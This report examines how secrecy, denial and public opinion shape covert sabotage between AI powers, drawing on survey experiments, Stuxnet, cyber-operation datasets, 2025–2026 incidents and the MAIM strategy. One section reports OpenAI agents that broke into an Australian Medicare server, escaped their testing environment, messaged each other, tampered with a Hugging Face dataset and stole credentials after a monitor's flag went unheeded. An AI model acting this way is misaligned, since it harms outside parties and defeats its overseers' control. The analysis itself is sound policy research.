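### Doubt, delay and anger

The tanker stories included a foreign minister who spoke up, but after a cyberattack the accused state may say nothing, and the public may have only its own government's word about who did it. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey of 2,025 people by a team that included Ryan Shandler. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary cyberattacks on the United States. In one, intelligence sources might be 70% certain that China was responsible, and in the other 40% certain that it was the United Kingdom. The descriptions also gave a proposed form of retaliation and the chance of escalation. Support for retaliation fell as the government became less certain of the culprit.

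Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023) varied the type of attack, the damage it did, how certain the government was about the attacker, and when the attack was discovered. For both physical attacks and cyberattacks, people were less willing to retaliate if the government had discovered the attack late or was unsure who was behind it. The amount of damage made little difference, and support for retaliation was high even after small attacks.

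If delay alone calms people, A might get some of the benefit of secrecy by hiding the sabotage while it was under way and disclosing it a year later, when B's public might be less eager for revenge. That would favour clandestine operations over covert ones, and a law requiring disclosure after a fixed period over permanent silence. But in the experiment, the delay was in discovering the attack. B's citizens might react quite differently if they learned that their own government had known for a year and kept quiet.

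Severity did matter in an experiment by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, reported in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). Americans wanted harsher retaliation the more severe they judged a cyberattack to be, though there was no clear line between attacks they would tolerate and attacks they would not. They generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, and supported escalation only under some conditions. The two findings may be compatible, because Leal and Musgrave measured how severe people thought an attack was, while Hedgecock and Sukin varied the damage itself, and people can disagree about how serious the same damage is.

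Sabotaging B's training run would kill nobody, and voters might find it hard to picture. Earlier surveys reviewed by Hedgecock and Sukin found that people were less willing to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects, and preferred restraint after foreign interference in an election. B's public might therefore be calmer than B's leaders fear, in which case secrecy would avert less danger. But if politicians had spent years telling voters that the country's survival depended on winning an AI race, voters might treat the loss of a model as a grave attack.

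Denial may also work better on foreigners than on the people who were attacked. In *Can you have it both ways?*, Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) told respondents about a major terrorist attack, either on their own country or on a different one. Intelligence agencies and the media thought a fictional armed group had probably carried it out, but the group had not claimed responsibility. Everyone had the same evidence, but those whose own country was attacked were more likely to blame the group with confidence, partly because they were angrier, and anger tends to make people feel certain and want someone to blame.

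A's denial might therefore persuade B's allies but not B's voters, the people Carson's theory is most concerned with. If B announced that it had been sabotaged but didn't know by whom, its citizens, in their anger, might confidently blame a rival they already disliked and press for retaliation against an innocent country. That would give B's government a good reason to stay quiet, but only until its investigators had identified the attacker.

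Future military officers may react differently from the general public. Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor, and the attack was either cyber or armed. The cadets then chose one response from a list that ranged from doing nothing to physically attacking a state.

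Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it was more open than the original attack, for example if a cadet answered a cyberattack with physical force, or answered an insurgent attack by retaliating against the insurgents' sponsor. By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5.0% after an armed attack. But their responses to the more deniable attacks were less intense. 27% of cadets wanted a physical attack on Iran when the Iranian army had carried out the original attack, compared with 7% when insurgents sponsored by Iran had done it.

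Part of the first result comes from the way the researchers counted. A cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate, because nothing on the list went further. To see how much this could explain, Sukin and Hedgecock calculated how often cadets would escalate if they chose at random. After a cyberattack by the sponsored insurgents, 54% escalated, compared with 43% expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same insurgents, 9% did, compared with 29% expected by chance. So the pattern is real, but smaller than it looks in the raw percentages. Also, nobody in the stories denied anything, so the cadets may have been reacting to cyberattacks and insurgents themselves rather than to deniability.

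If officers in B thought like these cadets, B would be likely to retaliate against A's sabotage, though probably in a limited way. Secrecy could then replace a small chance of a large war with a long series of minor attacks, each of which might go wrong. The reprisals might also go beyond computer networks, since about a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with physical force.

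### How much people mind secrecy

The experiments so far measured how people respond to a foreign attack. In *Why So Secretive?* (2020), the political scientist Rachel Myrick studied how they judge secret operations by their own government. Myrick ran three experiments in November 2018, each with 1,000 American adults. Each respondent read two stories about crises abroad. In one, a dictator was torturing his people while rebels tried to overthrow him, and in the other, a civil war threatened to spread. The United States intervened in both. The government told the American public about one of the operations, chosen at random, and kept the other completely secret from them.

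Respondents rated their approval from 1 to 7, first when they read what the government planned to do and again after learning whether it had worked. The table gives the average effects in points on that scale.

| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before the outcome was known | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: an ordinary secret operation | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
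| Second: some respondents read that most Americans opposed intervening | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Third: experts agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

In the first experiment, before people knew the outcome, an open operation scored 4.17 on average, just above the midpoint of the scale, and a secret one scored about 3.57, just below it. Once they knew the outcome, secrecy mattered much less. A secret operation that succeeded scored about a point higher than an open one that failed.

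Respondents in the first experiment heard the result separately and then rated the operation a second time, which may have exaggerated the importance of success. Myrick therefore repeated the experiment with another 1,000 people, who read the whole story at once and gave a single rating. Secrecy mattered even less than before, and success had at least four times as large an effect as secrecy.

Opinion polls had suggested a stronger dislike of covert action. In a 2012 poll about preventing Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, Americans supported military action more than covert action. Myrick points out that people may answer this way because they expect covert action to fail or to involve unpleasant methods, and a poll can't separate those worries from an objection to secrecy itself.

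The second experiment is the most troubling for public consent. Some respondents read that more than 80% of Americans opposed interfering in the country, and they approved of the operation less, by about 0.3 points. But Myrick found no evidence that knowing about this opposition made them mind secrecy more. Secrecy lowered approval by less among these respondents (about 0.41 points) than among those told nothing about public opinion (about 0.73), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Secret military force also did not bother people more than secret money and weapons did.

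People objected most in the third experiment, where secrecy had no operational use. Tacit collusion between A and B is partly like this, since B already knows about the sabotage. A can still argue that silence prevents a war, but Myrick did not give respondents that reason, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would accept it. In a later experiment on diplomacy, reported in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, people found secrecy less acceptable when a government used it to avoid criticism at home.

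Even if B were a democracy, it could not count on that to turn A's voters against the sabotage. Many scholars think that democracies rarely fight each other because their citizens believe it is wrong, and that leaders who attack a fellow democracy do so covertly to escape their own voters. *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force* (Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo, 2023) tested this with a survey experiment. Respondents were more favourable towards covert intervention against democracies than the theory assumes. Even those who cared most about transparency saw practical benefits in covert action and had to weigh the two.

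These results also weaken Joseph and Malis's model of cover stories, in which leaders disguise a covert success because the public will punish them if it suspects how they achieved it. Myrick's respondents disapproved of secrecy but largely forgave it after a success, which is when a leader in the model needs a cover story. The model may fit better where the secret is more shameful than aid to rebels fighting a torturer.

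### Judging by the results people hear

In Myrick's experiments, the researcher told people whether the operation had worked, and they had no reason to doubt it. A's citizens would have to rely on officials, who want the sabotage to look like a success. If people care mostly about results, it matters a great deal who reports them, so a lack of concern about secrecy in the experiments doesn't mean that the public loses little when a government acts without its knowledge.

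People may also trust information more because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* describes three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, they read documents supposedly written by the State Department and the National Security Council, and judged the information better when the documents were secret. In the third, people again rated a National Security Council document more highly when it was presented as secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions when those were based on secret information.

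This habit is often reasonable, since governments do classify some of their best intelligence. But it gives the public a poor defence against a bad secret policy. If A's leader said that classified evidence showed the sabotage had delayed B's model by a year, many voters would be inclined to believe the claim because the evidence was classified, and they couldn't know that B's company had recovered in two months.

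Officials can also release favourable hints without accepting responsibility for them. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) calls this selective release of foreign policy secrets quasi-secrecy. In two experiments with nationally representative samples, messages from anonymous officials raised support for covert action more than messages from named ones. The effect came from people inferring that the policy was succeeding, not from party loyalty. A newspaper in A might quote an unnamed official saying that a rival's AI programme had suffered "setbacks". Readers could conclude that their government had done something clever, but legislators who wanted to question the official would not know whom to summon.

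An example with an invented success rate shows how much this could matter. Suppose that A's operations succeed 40% of the time whether they are open or secret, and that the public eventually hears about all of them. In Myrick's first experiment, success raised approval by about 1.2 points and secrecy lowered it by 0.16 once the outcome was known. An open operation would then add an average of 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 points. A secret one would add 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32 points if officials reported the results honestly. They could make up the difference by raising the reported success rate by 0.16 / 1.2, or about 13 percentage points, which means passing off two in every nine failures as successes. If they passed off more, a leader who cared only about approval would do better by acting secretly.

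The calculation leaves out any anger people might feel on discovering the lie, which none of these experiments measures. It also leaves out party loyalty, which affects how people judge work they can't see. Slick, Nguyen and Busby, in *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence*, report that in 2024, under President Biden, 85% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the intelligence agencies were effective in helping the president make sound foreign policy. In 2020, under President Trump, the figures were 79% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats. The agencies are unlikely to have changed that much in four years, so people were probably rating the president.

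Approving an operation afterwards is also different from consenting to its risks. Every version of Myrick's stories said that no American had died, so no respondent had to judge a secret operation that brought retaliation on their own town. Ratings given before respondents knew the outcome are closer to consent, because people had to accept or reject the plan while it could still go wrong. Those ratings show the larger objection, between 0.57 and 0.89 points. But even these respondents knew about the operation, and A's citizens could not consent to one their government kept secret from them, even if they would have tolerated it if asked.

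If most people in A would accept sabotage of foreign AI projects under some conditions, not asking them is harder to justify, because A's government could probably win support for a published law that set those conditions. Its remaining reason for hiding the policy would be the reaction in B. Respondents' approval of one operation also does not show that they would give officials a general power to act in secret. In the 2024 survey by Slick and colleagues, 65% of Americans thought the intelligence agencies could share more with the public without becoming less effective. Many people may therefore believe that some official secrecy has no operational use, and Myrick's respondents disliked that kind of secrecy most.

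The experiments undermine the hope that voters will deter secret operations by punishing the leaders who order them. A leader who expects to succeed, or to be believed when claiming success, has little to fear from an electorate that forgives secrecy this easily. Myrick similarly concludes that if voters care more about outcomes than process, democratic leaders have an incentive to act covertly whenever they are likely to succeed, even if the operation may come to light. This adds to the moral hazard that Carson acknowledged, and it makes accountability depend more on legislators and inspectors who can check the results. The public has only a vague idea of who oversees the intelligence agencies. When Slick and colleagues asked Americans in 2024 who was mainly responsible, 22% chose Congress, fewer than the 28% who chose the National Security Council, which works for the president.

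### Situations nobody has put to respondents

Respondents in these experiments never judged a government that hid an attack on its own country. In the tanker experiments, they always knew that an attack had happened, and in the Polish scenario they at least knew about the explosion and that Russia was the main suspect. In Myrick's, their own government was intervening. So the experiments cover A's denial and secrecy, but not B's silence, which tacit collusion requires.

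A survey experiment could fairly easily test how people would react to learning of B's silence. Respondents would read that a foreign state had sabotaged an AI company in their country a year earlier. One group would learn that the government had announced it at the time, another that the government had only just found out, and a third that the government had known all along and said nothing to avoid a war. Researchers could then compare how angry each group was, at whom, and how many people wanted to retaliate. If the third group blamed its own leaders and wanted no more revenge than the first, the main harm from exposure would be political. If it wanted more revenge, silence would have increased the danger of retaliation once the attack was exposed. The earlier calculation of the risk from exposed attacks assumed this extra anger.

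None of the stories in these experiments involved an attack on an AI project. The tankers were commercial ships, but the attackers sank them openly, and the attack in Somalia caused casualties. Sabotaging a training run would do invisible damage to a company that many citizens might not like. Some people in B might not think a private firm's lost computing time was worth risking a war over, while others might see the sabotage as the first move in a struggle to control the world's most powerful technology. Without a survey on that case, nobody can say which view would prevail.

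Almost all the evidence comes from Americans, who live in the world's strongest military power and have seen decades of CIA operations exposed. In the tanker experiments, hawkish and nationalistic respondents reacted to denials in much the same way as others, which suggests that the results might hold in countries where such attitudes are more or less common. Only a few comparisons between these groups found a reliable difference, and those followed no pattern. But the attacker's strength could matter as much as the public's attitudes, and the experiments varied it little. Citizens of a small democracy might want no retaliation at all against a great power that had sabotaged one of its AI companies, whatever the attacker said.

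The experiments also measure what people think a few minutes after reading a short text, when nobody is trying to change their minds. The tanker experiments excluded people who failed an attention test at the start, and more than 93% of the rest correctly recalled afterwards whether the attacker had admitted or denied the attack. Outside an experiment, people may skim the headlines and miss the denial, or hear about it from a politician who calls it an insult. An opposition party in B might spend weeks demanding revenge, or might accuse the government of inventing the attack to justify a larger military budget. Either campaign could move opinion by more than the 14-point difference between a denial and an admission.

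## Observed cyber operations and reported hostile acts around AI

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is a real case of sabotage, unlike the invented attacks that survey respondents judge, and enough about it is public to trace events from the decision to the retaliation. It was malicious software that the United States and Israel used to damage uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from David Sanger of the *New York Times*, who interviewed American, European and Israeli officials and published his account in June 2012.

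According to Sanger, President Bush started the operation in 2006 and Obama sped it up. Few officials knew about it. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2024 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped to get the software into the plant. The Dutch service knew that it was assisting sabotage, but not that the sabotage involved a new kind of weapon. If the report is right, a democracy took part in an attack that its cabinet knew nothing about.

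The planners wanted Iran's engineers to blame bad parts or their own incompetence, and for a while the engineers apparently did. In June 2010 a small security company in Belarus found the software, which had spread outside the plant by mistake. Private researchers worked out the likely target within a few months. No legislator, court or inspector general helped expose the operation.

Iranian officials at first denied any serious damage. In November 2010 President Ahmadinejad conceded that Iran's enemies had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges, though UN inspection data suggested that Iran had taken about 1,000 of them out of use. Playing down a known attack fits Carson's theory that victims try not to provoke hawks at home, but Iran's leaders may just have been embarrassed.

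Iran probably retaliated for Stuxnet, though it did not go to war. Between 2011 and 2013, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of dozens of American banks with traffic, which kept customers from reaching their accounts online. An internal American intelligence memo from 2013, later published by The Intercept, described these attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. If so, the banks' customers suffered some of the consequences of a secret policy.

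The American debate in 2012 was mostly about the leak, and much less about whether the United States should have used such a weapon at all. Republicans accused the White House of releasing secrets to make Obama look strong before the election, which he denied, and the Justice Department opened an investigation. James Cartwright, a retired general, eventually pleaded guilty to lying to the investigators, and Obama pardoned him. Dianne Feinstein complained that she had learned more from Sanger's book than from chairing the Senate intelligence committee.

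Nobody has settled whether the sabotage worked. Sanger reported that the Obama administration estimated that it had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, while other experts pointed out that Iran's enrichment had soon recovered. Ivanka Barzashka (2013) used inspectors' figures to argue that Iran's capacity had grown during the attacks. Outsiders could debate this only because international inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz and their counts became public. No inspector counts the processors in foreign AI data centres, so an official estimate that sabotage had delayed a rival's model by a year would be much harder to check.

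### How often cyber operations escalate

Stuxnet is one case, but Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, later joined by Benjamin Jensen, built a dataset of cyber operations between pairs of rival states. They include an operation if a government carried it out or backed it, its target mattered to national security, and public evidence, such as a forensic report or an official statement, supports the attribution. They also score each operation's severity, and reserve the top of the scale for attacks that kill people or cripple a national economy.

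| Version | Years covered | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| First published version | 2001–2011 | 110 |
| *Cyber Strategy*, a book by Valeriano, Jensen and Maness (2018) | 2000–2014 | 192 |
| Later update | 2000–2016 | 272 |
| Version 2.0 | 2000–2020 | 429 |

In the first version of the dataset, only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had used cyber operations against each other. Later versions found many more operations but a similar pattern. Victims usually did not visibly respond, or responded at about the same level or lower, and no operation is known to have started a war. Operations also rarely achieved much. In *Cyber Strategy*, only 11 of the 192 operations led to a political concession.

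These numbers are less reassuring about sabotage than about cyber operations as a whole. Of the 272 operations in the update to 2016, 148 were espionage, 89 caused disruption such as blocked websites, and only 35 aimed to degrade or destroy something. If every operation carried the same independent risk of starting a war, and that risk were more than about 1.1%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no wars in 272 operations. The same calculation for the 35 destructive operations rules out only risks above about 8%. The 5% risk per open attack in the earlier invented example is therefore still possible for sabotage, although it is far too high for espionage.

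Erica and Shawn Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), argue that cyber operations rarely escalate because of how they work. A state needs secret access to a target before it can attack, and cannot always get it when a crisis begins. The effects are uncertain and usually temporary. Because the attacker can deny involvement, the victim has room to hold back. Leaders sometimes choose a cyberattack as the milder option. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an air strike and the United States disrupted Iranian military computers.

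Secrecy and limited effects, both on this list, have very different implications for democratic control. If secrecy keeps cyber conflict small, disclosing operations is dangerous, but if the operations are just too weak to start wars, governments could disclose them at little risk.

The dataset gives some support to the view that cyber operations have limited effects. It includes only operations for which public evidence exists, so all of them were exposed. If exposure regularly led to irresistible demands for revenge, it should have done so in these cases. Evidence from war also supports this view. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) compared 1,841 cyberattacks in the conflict in Ukraine with the fighting there and found that the attacks had little effect on it, even though the two sides were already killing each other and neither needed secrecy to restrain its public.

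Secrecy may have helped in ways the counts do not capture. Many operations became public only months or years later, and Hedgecock and Sukin found that people are less willing to retaliate when their government discovers an attack late. Attackers usually denied responsibility. Victims also decided whether to disclose some operations, and a government that fears its own hawks will more readily disclose the theft of a database than the sabotage of a power plant. The data may therefore omit the operations most likely to cause a war.

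The evidence is strongest for minor operations, which a government could probably acknowledge without much danger. It is weakest for destructive operations, which a defender of secrecy has to rely on to make the case. A government that believed its security depended on a company's most advanced AI model might also not regard an attack that destroyed the model as limited.

### Hostile acts reported in 2025 and 2026

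The public reports of 2025 and 2026 describe copying, spying and influence campaigns. None of the incidents below involved a state sabotaging another country's AI project, and in some, the hackers used AI against targets unrelated to AI.

The longest-running dispute concerns distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own models. But in February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a second accusation in a letter to two senators on 10 June, alleging that operators linked to Alibaba had held another 28.8 million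 exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The public learned of this allegation about two weeks after the senators did.

The American government took longer to confirm the accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House warning in April. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies and the American models each had copied. The agencies said the activity began in late 2024, nearly two years earlier. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies were careful in describing Beijing's role. They wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying that the government ordered it. If the government did not order it, this was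 a commercial dispute rather than a hostile act by a state.

China's embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on the country's AI development. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted a Chinese expert who thought Anthropic wanted to protect a monopoly. Some American companies objected too. According to Caixin Global (2026), Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter in July asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with the unauthorised taking of data. Companies on both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the accused laboratories and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

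The advisory also recommended that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. But because the agencies published the recommendation, customers at least know that companies may do this and can argue about the policy.

*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a smaller campaign aimed at people who influence AI policy. The hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee in February, and from July as a former White House official and a former State Department economist. Fewer than ten people received the emails, some of which asked experts to help with a Senate report on AI export controls. The security firm Proofpoint linked the group to China through its software, servers and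 choice of targets, and thought the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes policy, not to steal technology. Proofpoint disclosed the campaign on 1 October, almost eight months after the first known email.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an apparent Russian espionage group that stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. The group also targeted Ukrainian and European government bodies. Of the reported incidents, this theft comes closest to state espionage against another country's AI technology.

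In the most prominent report, on 4 December 2026, the *New York Times* said that China-linked hackers had probably broken into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department with an AI hacking tool called Artex. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, notes that the *Times* had disclosed the CIA breach in November and that officials had since become more confident about China's role. The severity of the breaches was unclear. A headline in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* called the systems classified, but Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that officials described the CIA system as unclassified and used for analysing public information. The CIA declined to comment and Trump acknowledged only one of the FBI breaches, so readers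 had no official statement to settle the point.

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an operation in early July in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. An Israeli security firm reported the operation in mid-August. Taiwan's digital ministry then confirmed that an AI agent had broken into government systems, but did not say who was behind it.

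| Reported act | Who disclosed it | Delay | Government confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of American models by Chinese companies | Anthropic, then three US agencies | Weeks for Alibaba; nearly two years for the agencies' full account | Yes, but only "likely" awareness in Beijing |
| Phishing of AI policy experts | Proofpoint | Up to eight months | None reported |
| Theft of drone vision software | Anthropic | Up to nine months | None reported |
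| Breaches of US agencies with Artex | Unnamed officials, through the press | Apparently weeks | Trump acknowledged one FBI breach |
| AI-run intrusion in Taiwan | An Israeli security firm | About six weeks | The intrusion, not its source |

Private companies made most of the first disclosures. This is useful because they don't need a government's permission to speak, but it leaves the public dependent on businesses that choose which attacks to reveal. Disclosure can also take years. Lee describes hacking platforms that a Chinese contractor had run since 2018 for clients including China's main intelligence service. The Justice Department seized the platforms in August 2026 and described intrusions that included some at American energy laboratories two years earlier.

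In nearly all the reports, American and allied organisations accuse Chinese and Russian hackers. No comparable report describes an American operation against a Chinese AI laboratory. There may have been none, or they may have gone unreported, because American companies have less reason to look for them and, as Lee notes, Chinese AI companies do not publish reports on the misuse of their models. American citizens therefore know more about what foreign governments may be doing to American AI than about what their own government may be doing to foreign AI.

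### Who opposes data centres?

Another allegation is that China secretly encourages Americans to oppose data centres. There is good evidence that some Chinese accounts have tried. In June 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write messages against data centres. OpenAI thought a private Chinese firm with provincial governments as clients had probably run them, according to Brumfiel's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). In August the social media platform X disclosed about 200,000 suspected fake accounts from China. About 200 of those, or one in a thousand, had opposed American data centres, according to testimony to a House subcommittee reported in IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026).

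Evidence that the accounts changed anyone's mind is much weaker. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites polls in which registered voters were evenly split on having a data centre nearby in August 2025, but opposed it by 71% to 21% in May 2026. A few hundred accounts are unlikely to have caused such a large change. People near the sites also have ordinary reasons to object, such as electricity bills, water use and noise. The opposition crosses party lines. Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, reports that Republicans led 55% of it.

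Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, the witness who gave the figure of 200 accounts, also said that a network of American nonprofit groups backed by a businessman in Shanghai had affected 21 local campaigns and contributed to delays or reductions in about $23.6 billion of planned investment. "Contributed to" leaves open how much of that investment would have been delayed or reduced anyway. Lyman himself told the subcommittee that Americans had genuine concerns that needed to be heard.

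In May 2026 hundreds of people in Utah protested against a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, reports that the project's lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. O'Leary later said he had no evidence, and now faces a defamation suit. The Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, also told an audience that the opposition was not "organic and local" and that some of it was foreign "dark money".

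Republican committee leaders in the House asked the FBI to brief them on foreign influence in opposition to data centres. E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* notes that the reports they relied on did not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. Power The Future, the group behind one of those reports, celebrated the request in *House Republicans Launch Probe After PTF Exposes Foreign Anti-Data Center Campaigns* and said that its research had exposed national environmental organisations. This shifted the focus from Chinese interference to domestic political opponents.

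Critics in this dispute could contest the claims because the evidence was mostly public. Journalists could compare 200 accounts with 200,000, and the Utah organisers could challenge O'Leary to produce his proof. Suppose instead that residents of B opposed a data centre and a minister announced that classified intelligence linked them to A. The residents could not see the evidence, and the experiments on secret information suggest that many voters would give it extra weight because it was secret. If A had in fact sabotaged a company in B and rumours of it had spread, the accusation would sound even more plausible. The minister might also be right, since a rival that sabotages training runs might well pay for protests too.

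Legislators could reduce this danger by treating claims about foreign accounts separately from claims that a particular group of citizens is working for a foreign state. A government that has found foreign accounts can usually publish them, as X and OpenAI did, without revealing much about its methods. The claim about citizens is more serious, and a minister who can't publish the evidence for it should at least have to show it to a committee that includes the opposition. At a June hearing on Chinese economic espionage, the civil rights advocate John Yang asked Congress to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" and warned against broad measures that fall on people of Chinese descent (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

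Dismissing local opponents as foreign agents would also weaken public consent to AI policy. Citizens can vote on whether to host a data centre that might become a target in a secret conflict, even though they cannot vote on the conflict itself.

### Accidents that look like attacks

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent belonged to the American company OpenAI, which had asked it to research medical spending. No state ordered or carried out the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the intrusion from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health research agency. It then made the Medicare site's server run its instructions and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI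 found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented its agent's June breach of a Medicare portal by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, which staff checked once a day. Officials confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told Australia's signals intelligence agency the same day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

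The delay matters because Australia could have found the intrusion first. If its analysts had noticed it in late June, they would have seen someone abroad try one health agency, move on to another, and run commands on a government server without a password, which looks very much like espionage. OpenAI did not find the activity until August, so if Australia had asked about it earlier, the company might truthfully have said it knew nothing. Australia is an American ally and would probably have accepted an explanation, but China might not have if the same agent had broken into a Chinese ministry.

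OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face that summer, an AI company that runs a widely used site for sharing models and data. Otto (2026) reported for CyberScoop that the agents began leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI service in May, and later used flaws in that service to escape their testing environment. In July they tampered with a dataset on Hugging Face so that it would run their code, and stole credentials. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue. Judged only by what happened on Hugging Face's computers, this looked more like sabotage of an AI company than any of the state-linked incidents above did. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese laboratory, its government could easily have concluded that the United States had attacked it.

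Investigators could once use an operation's sophistication as a rough guide to who was responsible, since only a well-funded group could run a complicated operation against many targets. Anthropic's September report concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable guide, because AI lets individuals do work that once required a skilled team.

Official denials are not much help if governments also deny their real attacks. Suppose state B finds an intrusion from state A and thinks there is a 20% chance that it was an accident. If A denies every operation, real or not, B learns nothing from its denial and the chance remains 20%. If A had a record of admitting nine out of ten of its real operations when asked, a denial would raise the chance of an accident to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%. A policy of covert action therefore makes A less believable when it has done nothing, which is when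 it most needs B to believe it. Its planners may overlook this effect.

The Australian public learned of the breach two weeks after the email, and the usual forms of accountability followed. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in response to a senator's request. Parliament would have had no reason to ask for these messages if ministers had mistaken the breach for a foreign attack and kept it secret to avoid a confrontation. Even in this case, the messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

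## Strategic analyses of sabotage between AI powers

No state was reported in 2025 or 2026 to have sabotaged another country's AI project, so strategists reason about such a conflict from premises and scenarios. They can work out what a policy of sabotage would demand of a government and its citizens, but not how often sabotage would happen or whether it would work.

### The argument for MAIM

The best-known argument is the five-step case for MAIM that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

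1. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten every state that lacked it. If its owner kept control of it, the owner could dominate the others. If the owner lost control, everyone would be in danger.
2. Major powers would therefore try to stop a rival from building it.
3. They could do so fairly easily, because data centres are large and exposed. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.
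4. A state that tried to get far ahead would have to expect sabotage before it succeeded.
5. If all sides understand this, they hold back, and they have a reason to accept inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become too large for rivals to close.

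Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM involves sabotage before one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The paper recommends a series of increasingly severe interventions if a rival races ahead despite the threat. Voters who accepted the threat hoping it would never be carried out would not have agreed to that campaign.

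### Who needs to know about the threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain their escalation ladders to each other. Strictly speaking, only the people who decide whether to start a dangerous project have to understand the threat, so two dictators could reach that understanding in a private meeting.

In a democracy, the decision to automate AI research may belong to a company. Suppose state A privately warns state B's government that it will sabotage any project that does this, and B's government tells nobody. The managers of a company in B could then start such a project without knowing about the threat. To prevent this, B's government would have to tell the company about the threat or forbid the project without explaining why.

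Some measures meant to keep MAIM stable would also be very hard to carry out in secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends putting large data centres in remote places so that an attack would not endanger cities, and reaching understandings not to fortify them. B's government could hardly ask a company to leave an expensive building vulnerable without telling its owners why. People living near a remote site would also want to know that the government had chosen it because a foreign power might attack the data centre.

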